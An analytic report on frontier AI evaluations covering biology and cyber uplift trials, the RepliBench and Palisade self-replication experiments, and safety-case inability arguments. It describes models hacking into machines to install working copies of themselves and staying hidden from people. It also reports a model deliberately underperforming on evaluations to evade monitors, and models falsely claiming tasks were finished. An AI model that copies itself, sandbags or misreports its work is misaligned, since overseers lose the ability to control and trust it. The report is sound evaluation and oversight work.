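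The review found no sign that any outside group had assessed Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological capabilities before release, although Anthropic had outside groups test the model for some other risks. The review recommends that an outside assessor get all the non-public data behind the decision and be allowed to publish a conclusion. Someone other than the developer could then check the rubrics, the experts' ratings and the reasoning, while dangerous details stayed secret. AISI could open its own secret biology tasks to outside experts in the same way.

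## Whether good answers become finished work: a laboratory trial and RAND's hacking study

Two randomized trials have tested whether people with little experience can turn a model's advice into finished work. One took place in a biology laboratory. In the other, RAND, an American research institute, gave people hacking tasks.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A METR researcher then helped the non-profit Active Site run a trial to test whether novices could use such models to do the laboratory work itself.

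### Eight weeks without a teacher

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, gave them all four hours of training in how to use AI models, and then randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers.

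The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and they were inexperienced but probably more able than most people. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where the general population averages 100.

Five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants first had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble two circular pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA. The researchers used unrelated, harmless materials for each task, so nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

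Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be the share of each group that succeeded at all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

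In some ways the trial was easier than a real project. The laboratory was already built and stocked, and the researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants could complete the core sequence by passing three separate tests without building on their own earlier work. But they could not ask another person for help or study the tasks at home, as a real actor could.

### Four completions against five

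Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hurt. It is more useful to ask how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 19% with the internet alone and 40% with AI. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial was much less sensitive than intended. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant result.

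The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. From a baseline of 6.6%, doubling the odds would mean that 12% of the AI group finished, and tripling them would mean 17%. So if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who could do the work, the trial would probably not have detected it.

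The trial could probably have detected a much larger effect. In AISI's study of written protocols, access to AI multiplied the odds of a feasible plan by 4.7. The same increase in odds would have raised the trial's completion rate from 6.6% to 25%, a ratio of 3.8. That is above the trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Any help AI gave these novices in the laboratory was therefore probably smaller than the help it gave AISI's non-experts in writing protocols, though the participants and models differed.

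### The separate tasks

Hong and colleagues published differences and ratios for the individual tasks, from which the counts below follow.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring volumes | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
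| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The evidence that AI helped is probably clearest for growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a difference that is statistically significant on its own. But the researchers tested four tasks this way and didn't correct for running multiple tests. If AI made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would show a result this strong about 10% of the time.

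In the DNA task, 22 people with AI and 18 without reached the halfway mark, which was one piece of DNA with at most a few errors. Finishing required both pieces with no errors, and 12 people with AI managed it, compared with 14 without. These numbers are too small to show that AI made finishing harder, but an evaluator who scored only the halfway mark could have reported a benefit that had disappeared by the end.

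Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group was ahead on all of them except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task also fails every later step, so an early lead of a few people can carry through the whole sequence. Using a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

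### What the pooled estimate can support

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related and that some participants are more skilled than others. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes the possibilities that AI has no effect or makes success less likely, but under the model the probability that AI helps is about 86%.

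The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the raw ratio was 0.79, by drawing on results from tasks where more people succeeded. That is reasonable when one result rests on nine people, but it assumes that the effect of AI help on one task helps predict its effect on another. The DNA task, where the AI models' advice was poor, is a reason to doubt this.

The upper limit of 2.62 applies to each task, and the effect on a whole project could be larger. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. But the tasks in this trial were far from independent. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try the virus task. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success with the virus, about 2% of the internet group would have completed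 everything. Three times as many did, presumably because the same capable people succeeded at both.

On the easiest core task, growing cells, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had 1.9 times the odds of success. People with access to AI had about 1.8 times the odds of those without it.

### Why expert-level answers did not help more

Many people would expect novices to fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from doing the work. Some of the evidence fits that explanation. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in text.

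But growing cells depends heavily on such know-how, and more than half of the internet group managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on inexperience to stop people. The cell-growing result supports this argument, but the low completion rate for all three tasks does not. That low rate could have causes other than a lack of skill.

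One of those causes was wrong advice from the models. Assembling DNA required participants to choose the right fragments and materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. Joe Torres, who co-led the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

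SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This matters for forecasting because newer models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can teach a novice manual skills. The analysis also shows that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In its main example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong fragments and method, while a 2026 model recommended the correct ones.

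Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although photographs are one of the few ways to show a model what is happening at the bench. The heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, while AISI allows 2.5 million for a single attempt at a narrow cyber task. The two counts may not cover the same text, but the trial clearly tested modest use of the models.

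Novices get less out of a model than it can offer, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. But the models alone often did better than novices using them. Hindustan Times reports that on SecureBio's virology test, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55–61%. The models tested alone may have been newer than those the novices used, which would explain part of the gap.

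More AI use did not clearly help in the laboratory. People who used more tokens per session had 1.4 times the odds of growing cells successfully, but the interval, from 0.7 to 2.7, includes no effect. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

The last explanation is that eight weeks was too short. The AI group tended to get further on each task, and some of its members might have finished with more time. They might also have stayed stuck, as the newer Mythos checkpoint apparently did in its unfinished attempts on The Last Ones. Only a longer trial could show which. A determined novice outside the trial isn't limited to 39 sessions, so the low completion rate is a poor guide to what such a person could do in a year.

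### AISI's successful novices

In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. These results don't necessarily contradict Active Site's trial, in which some novices also succeeded, both with and without AI. Cells were grown successfully by 53 novices with AI and 42 without it, and a virus was produced by 14 with AI and 9 without it. AISI gives no figures for a comparison group, which it would need to show that the model made the difference.

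AISI also does not say which tasks it set, how many people took part or how many failed, though it hopes to publish more of this work. For now, its statement shows that inexperienced people can succeed, but the trial is better evidence of how much AI helps.

### No trial yet with 2026 models

The trial's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with models from 2026. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues comes closest, but better advice does not show that a novice would recognise it as good, follow it correctly and finish the work.

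*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends a new randomized trial every six months. GovAI sees finding skilled staff, more than cost, as the main obstacle. Active Site's results appeared six months after the last session, so even on that schedule each trial would describe models that developers had already replaced. GovAI also wants trials with experts, whom AI might help in different ways, and warns that nobody yet knows whether randomized trials like these overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

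Repeating the trial could change views of the risk considerably. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift. If the internet group again completed the core sequence 6.6% of the time, fivefold uplift would mean 33% with AI. A trial of the same size would almost certainly detect that difference.

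### RAND's hackers and their chatbots

In cyber, testers did try again with newer models, and the result changed completely. AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds, including some in cybersecurity. Half could use chatbots such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

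Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked capture-the-flag tasks, and had up to eight hours. This time limit can't be used as a task length for calculating a time horizon, because almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND found that AI had mostly insignificant effects on completion.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. If half the participants were novices, there were about 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be around 20 points. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI helps novices more.

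Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", because the models seem to have given people basic skills, and perhaps the motivation to continue, without helping equally on every later step. The laboratory trial showed a similar pattern, so in either study an evaluator who measured only how many people started would have overestimated how many would finish.

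Refusals also slowed the hackers down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and one in five of the whole AI group needed at least three follow-ups. Hong and colleagues had switched off the safety classifiers for the laboratory trial, so it came closer to measuring what the models could do, while RAND measured what ordinary users could get from them.

### The same challenges, given to an agent

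RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is a reasonable inference, but RAND did not test it with a new group of novices. A beginner might not recognise a stuck process or know when to restart it. The prompts also don't show that a beginner would have chosen a sensible target, since the challenge supplied one. One model also built on progress an earlier model had left on a system, so at least one of the times and costs may be too low.

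The models were newer than those in the trial, and they acted on their own instead of advising a person. RAND's comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. To do so, researchers would have to run the 2025 models as agents and give people the 2026 models as chatbots. Results from other tests suggest that both changes mattered. In August 2025, GPT-5 working as an agent scored about 40% on CVE-Bench, whose tasks take people between two and five hours, while RAND's participants struggled with the same model as a chatbot, though on different tasks. By November, a newer model had doubled that CVE-Bench score.

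Agents may not help all users equally, either. Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day contest. It found large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial because teams chose whether to use AI and the company sells cyber training, but it is a reason to test RAND's conclusion on actual beginners.

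### From advising to acting

When a model only advises, the user has to ask a useful question, understand the answer, carry it out correctly and describe the result well enough for the next piece of advice. A mistake at any of these steps can make the work fail even when the advice is good. In the laboratory trial, participants sent about 23 prompts a day, or roughly one every ten minutes. An agent on a computer runs its own commands, reads the results and can try something else within seconds.

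This removes much of what held RAND's participants back. Novices no longer need to understand each step, so their lack of skill matters only when the agent gets stuck or needs a decision. Tests in which a model completes a narrow task alone also become more informative, because they are weak evidence of what a person can do by carrying out the model's advice but much stronger evidence of what a person can do by handing over the whole task.

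In a laboratory, somebody or something else has to handle the materials, and the model receives evidence of a mistake only if the user reports it or sends a photograph. Results also come more slowly. Participants who submitted DNA for checking, for example, waited up to 24 hours. If a step works one time in three, an agent that can try ten times in an afternoon has a 98% chance of at least one success, while a novice with time for two tries has a 56% chance.

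Robots can do the physical lab work in place of people. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed more than 36,000 experiments to lower the cost of making a common test protein, and the robots carried them out. The cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record.

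People still chose the goal, set the limits within which GPT-5 could work, and improved some of the ingredients. The experiments used no living cells, which avoided one of the difficulties the novices faced. Even so, the project went through only six rounds in six months. Automation let the model run thousands of experiments at once, but it had to wait about a month between rounds of results, and an attack on a computer network has no comparable delay.

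The Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group, surveyed 300 industry leaders in spring 2026. Of these, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the wet laboratory, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. The survey covers legitimate companies, which can already hire skilled staff and so have less to gain from AI in laboratory work than a novice would.

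Laboratory robots are becoming easier to access, though. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened a service that lets scientists submit a protocol in plain language and get a price for having robots run it. A novice who used such a service would not need manual skill or a laboratory. But the company running the robots receives every protocol, so it has a chance to refuse a dangerous one. Nobody has that chance when an agent runs on the attacker's own computer.

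## RepliBench: splitting self-replication into parts

An attacker who runs an agent on his own computer can switch it off. A self-replicating model would find other machines and copy itself onto them, and people might not be able to switch them all off. Evaluators can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads, because they might not be able to stop it if it did.

AISI published an alternative in April 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* breaks self-replication down into smaller tasks and tests each one separately.

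### Four stages and their tasks

AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method that safety engineers use to work out which smaller failures could together cause an accident. AISI asked what a model would need to replicate, then what each of those things would require, until every branch ended in something it could test. This produced 20 evaluations in four groups, with 65 tasks in total (a caption in the same post gives 86).

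| Stage | What the model has to do | Published example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own parameters out of a controlled system | Copy a set of weights past security of varying strength |
| Obtaining compute | Get the money or computers to run new copies | Open an account with a cloud provider, or pass an identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Set itself up on new machines | Install a copy that can make a further copy |
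| Persisting | Keep its machines and evade human control for long periods | Set up central control of several machines to a fixed specification |

The tasks run in a sandbox, and AISI simulates outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where it can. In the account task, for example, it simulates the emails and text messages that confirm a new customer's identity. AISI also simulates the people a model tries to persuade to give it money.

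These simulations are easier than the real services in at least one way, because a real cloud provider can become suspicious later and close the account. A failure in the simulation is therefore more informative than a success. None of the models passed AISI's simple identity check, so they would probably have failed a stricter one at a real bank.

### Results up to summer 2025

AISI first tested seven models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine of them.

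That score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. A model with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt would therefore be counted as solving the task about half the time, because 1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5. The measure is appropriate if a model can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the model's ability if one failed attempt would expose it.

The models did well on tasks with a clearly defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website. They had trouble with the identity check, getting weights past realistic security, and setting up copies that would keep running. AISI expected newer image-generating models to do much better on the identity check.

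Models failed some tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. They claimed to have finished without taking any action, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. The scores may therefore understate the models' abilities.

AISI's Trends Report has newer results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. Averaged over repeated attempts, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and compute, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. At the time, AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

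The weak stages came late, so a model that fails at one of them has already opened accounts, made payments and rented machines. Investigators could trace these actions, whereas a failure at the start would leave little evidence.

### What an average hides

An average of 60% over 11 evaluations could include four on which the model never succeeds, if it averages 94% on the other seven. Suppose a model succeeds at the four stages 90%, 90%, 60% and 5% of the time. If the stages are independent and the model gets one try at each, then

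average = (90% + 90% + 60% + 5%) / 4 ≈ 61%

chance of completing all four = 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.05 ≈ 2.4%

The next table compares this invented model with three others.

| Weights | Compute | Replicating | Persisting | Average | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 5% | 61% | 2.4% |
| 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 5% | 66% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 72.5% | 24% |

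The first two models have the same average, but the second is almost six times as likely to complete the chain. Perfecting the two strongest stages, as in the third row, hardly helps. Raising the weakest stage from 5% to 50% makes success ten times as likely.

A chain can't succeed more often than its weakest stage, whether or not the stages are independent. If the separate success rates also hold within the chain, the first model can complete it at most 5% of the time. The lowest stage score is therefore more useful than the average for judging a model's chance of completing the whole chain.

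A low chance per attempt isn't necessarily reassuring, though. At 2.4%, a model that could retry freely would need about 41 attempts on average to produce one lasting copy, which could then make its own attempts.

### The parts joined together

RepliBench never tests its parts in one continuous attempt. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested a simplified version of self-replication this way in more than 1,000 experiments. The model had to break into another computer and install a working copy of a model on it. The researchers tracked eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the installation.

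Closed models such as Claude can't copy their own weights, which stay on the developer's servers, so they had to install an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. Each step's success rate covers only the runs that completed the previous step.

| Model | Release | Average over the eight steps | Weakest step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
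| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 78% | 23% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 86% | 23% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 85% | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the average rose by only 11 percentage points, but the success rate for the whole chain rose fivefold. The main obstacle had also changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4 mostly failed at copying the weights. Opus 4.5 usually managed that, but only six of the 26 copies it started ever answered a request. An evaluator with only Opus 4's results would have known to watch the copying step, but not that a later step would also be an obstacle.

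All three models broke into the target in nearly every run, so a test of the break-in alone would have shown no progress. GPT-5 gained access in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4, released seven months later, produced one in 12 of 36 runs.

Even this test left out parts of self-replication that RepliBench covers. No model had to earn money, and the closed models did not have to obtain their own weights. The researchers counted a copy as successful once it answered a request, so they did not test whether it could survive for weeks. The targets were also easy. Each had one planted weakness and no defences, and the prompt told the model which computer to attack.

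In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, spread through three more machines on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Each copy attacked the next machine through a different weakness. In separate runs against the first target, the model succeeded 33% of the time, so three successes in a row would be fairly unlikely if the later targets were equally hard. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but one run can't show how often it would work.

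### What separate tests leave out

When evaluators test a stage separately, they start the model fresh, with working versions of everything the earlier stages should have produced. In a real attempt, the model has to continue from whatever it actually produced, with less of its memory free. Air and colleagues had the open-weight models hand the installation over to a fresh agent because a single agent risked running out of memory.

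Some runs failed at the handover between breaking in and installing. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the first target in 30 of 47 runs but launched the second agent in only 15. Testing the two parts separately would have missed these failures. The newer Qwen3.6-27B failed at this point in only one of 28 runs, so later models may well overcome the problem.

A decomposition can also include steps that a model doesn't need. On the second target, models gained full control in 107 of 114 runs, but only 90 runs had passed the milestone before it, because the target's weakness let models skip that milestone. Multiplying the success rates of the steps would therefore have underestimated the models.

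A bigger problem is that the plan may leave out another route to replication. AISI claims only that "under the model we are considering", an AI system that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate. In 2025, the identity check was one of the main obstacles. But a model that breaks into a computer doesn't have to rent one, so it doesn't need an account, money or an identity. An open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights either. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents discovered on their own that the weights were available online and downloaded them.

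Assumptions about hardware can go out of date just as quickly. In May 2026, Air and colleagues thought the main bottleneck outside the laboratory was probably finding vulnerable servers with powerful enough graphics processors. Five months later, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. If small models can use such devices, a lack of suitable servers would no longer stop them from spreading, though it could still limit larger models.

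### Staying unnoticed

AISI notes that a model replicating in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. Avoiding detection can't be a separate stage, because it applies throughout. A model might complete a payment, a transfer and an installation correctly and still fail because the three together attracted attention.

Persistence is particularly hard to test. AISI's example task ends when the model has built a control system that meets the specification. A short test can't show how long a real system would survive people's efforts to find and remove it.

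In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in Palisade's study, compared its test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks even moderate monitoring could make the results much less alarming, because an intruder that sends 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes.

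Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine where companies work with AI, and that each copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers intrusions in general, and most intruders don't need to move so much data. O'Reilly's objection is stronger for an ordinary office network than for a data centre full of AI servers. Neither the objection nor the reply applies well to household devices, which are rarely monitored and could run only much smaller models. The experiment can't settle the disagreement because its targets had no intrusion detection.

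### Whether the parts give early warning

AISI cautions that a model that succeeds on RepliBench may not be able to do the same things in a real setting, because the tasks are simplified. It says even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without instructions. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its tests. It still considers the results valuable for understanding what models can do on their own.

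RepliBench could give early warning because evaluators can see the separate abilities improve before any model can combine them. Palisade's results fit this. In summer 2025, the best models averaged over 60% on AISI's 11 evaluations, but of two models released around that time, Opus 4 completed Palisade's chain in 6% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 completed it in 81% of runs. The two tests use different tasks, so these results can't establish a standard delay, but dismissing the 60% because no model could yet do the whole operation would have left well under a year before a model could do a simplified version.

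Small models may now be at a similar point. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match that performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

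That forecast concerns the simplified tests, and the security steps removed from them could become the next bottleneck. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports Anthropic's caveat that it had not demonstrated a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a system to spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies. That would give defenders more time, but they could not shut it down from a central point.

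AISI's posts up to 26 October 2026 include no RepliBench results from after 2025, though AISI has often shared test results only with governments and AI companies. In March 2026 it introduced a separate benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, one ability that an escaping model might need.

Developers have also given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first treated it as a reason to require stronger safeguards, later made it only a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from its safeguard thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases. Under these policies, better performance at the weakest stage would not by itself trigger stronger safeguards at Anthropic or delay a release at OpenAI.

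## From test results to claims: the inability argument and its limits

AISI reasoned that a model which can't do all the parts of self-replication probably can't do the whole. This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, with its failures in tests as the evidence. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues from GovAI and AISI observed that developers at the time relied largely on such arguments, often without spelling them out. They wrote out the argument in full for cyberattacks and marked where it could fail.

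They used the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers in such industries maintain them from the start of a system's development until they decommission it, but the cyber template covers only the decision to release a model.

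### The template, link by link

The argument starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer then divides the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical training but no security background uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues advise testing the easiest scenarios first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

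It may be reasonable to assume that a person who fails an easy task will also fail a harder one, but that assumption is doubtful for models. In Irregular's tests on real systems, both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. A model could therefore fail in a scenario that experts consider easy and still help with a harder one.

The list of scenarios may also be incomplete. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, and nobody can list methods that don't exist yet. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released.

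The next link connects each scenario to proxy tasks. In the example, these are two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Evaluators set a pass mark for each level of attacker, ideally by testing people at that level who have only the internet. The argument then requires that a model that fails the tasks would also fail in the real scenario. Kimi K3 shows how this can go wrong, since it never reached ExploitBench's last milestone but once completed The Last Ones. A developer who wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose tasks that the model fails.

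Finally, evaluators have to show that the model failed because it lacked the ability. They must try to get its best performance through better prompts, tools, scaffolds and extra training, which is called elicitation. To represent a sophisticated attacker, they should continue until they see no more failures caused by the setup and further effort brings little improvement. The second condition is hard to meet, since all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Many evaluators stop far earlier.

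A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that existing models could do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when experiments pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. Developers can therefore no longer dismiss sandbagging by arguing that models are incapable of it, though this result is not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted.

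The template treats each claim as simply true or false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an assurance method that expresses belief in the final claim as a probability. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of six claims, all of which the conclusion needs. If doubts about the claims are independent, the chance that all six hold is

0.9^6 ≈ 53%

Without the assumption of independence, the probability that the safety argument is correct could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. A figure of 53% would be a weak basis for releasing a model, though it would not mean a 47% chance that the model is dangerous, since a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

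### "Cannot" and "can"

If every way of carrying out an operation requires a certain skill, a model without that skill can't carry out the operation alone. A model with the skill may still be unable to, because the operation may require other skills too. The claim a test result supports therefore depends on which kind of task the model passed or failed.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Failure on a short task that every route requires | "Cannot", at the level of effort tested |
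| Failure on a short task that some routes avoid | Little, because an attacker can choose another route |
| Success on short tasks | The failures no longer support "cannot", but "can" remains unproven |
| Failure on a range | "Cannot yet do this alone on this network" |
| Success on a range | "Can, under these conditions" |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's ranges lack some of the defences of real networks, so the last row needs its qualification.

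Success on short tasks still counts for something. How much depends on how often models that can't carry out the operation pass them too. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out an operation, and that any model able to do so would pass the short suite. If only one in ten incapable models would pass, a pass raises the probability to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 71%

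If nine in ten would pass, it rises only to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 22%

These numbers are invented, but saturation does change a suite this way. Once nearly every new model passes, evaluators learn almost nothing from a pass.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). The claim about safety is too strong for weak models. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds, so it was clear without a cyber range test that it couldn't take over a network. For the strongest models of 2026, the claim is close to right, but short tests often can't establish danger either.

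### When a developer can no longer say "cannot"

The same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next capability level might soon be "difficult or impossible", according to Zhang.

A developer in this position can take the precaution of treating the model as capable. OpenAI did this with Astra's biological and chemical abilities, which it classed as High, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated and is considering dropping them.

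On one of the three, the result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63%. OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, which raised the score to 54, or 90%. The threshold was 80%, so without this rule Astra would have reached it only by answering at least 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. Counting refusals as successes is the right way to avoid mistaking a refusal for ignorance, though it would be a poor way to prove that the model has the knowledge.

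For the higher Critical level in biology, OpenAI still uses an inability argument. A model reaches that level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. In the four current tests, models predict the results of biological experiments. Astra fell below the threshold on all four, coming closest on one where it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says the other three thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

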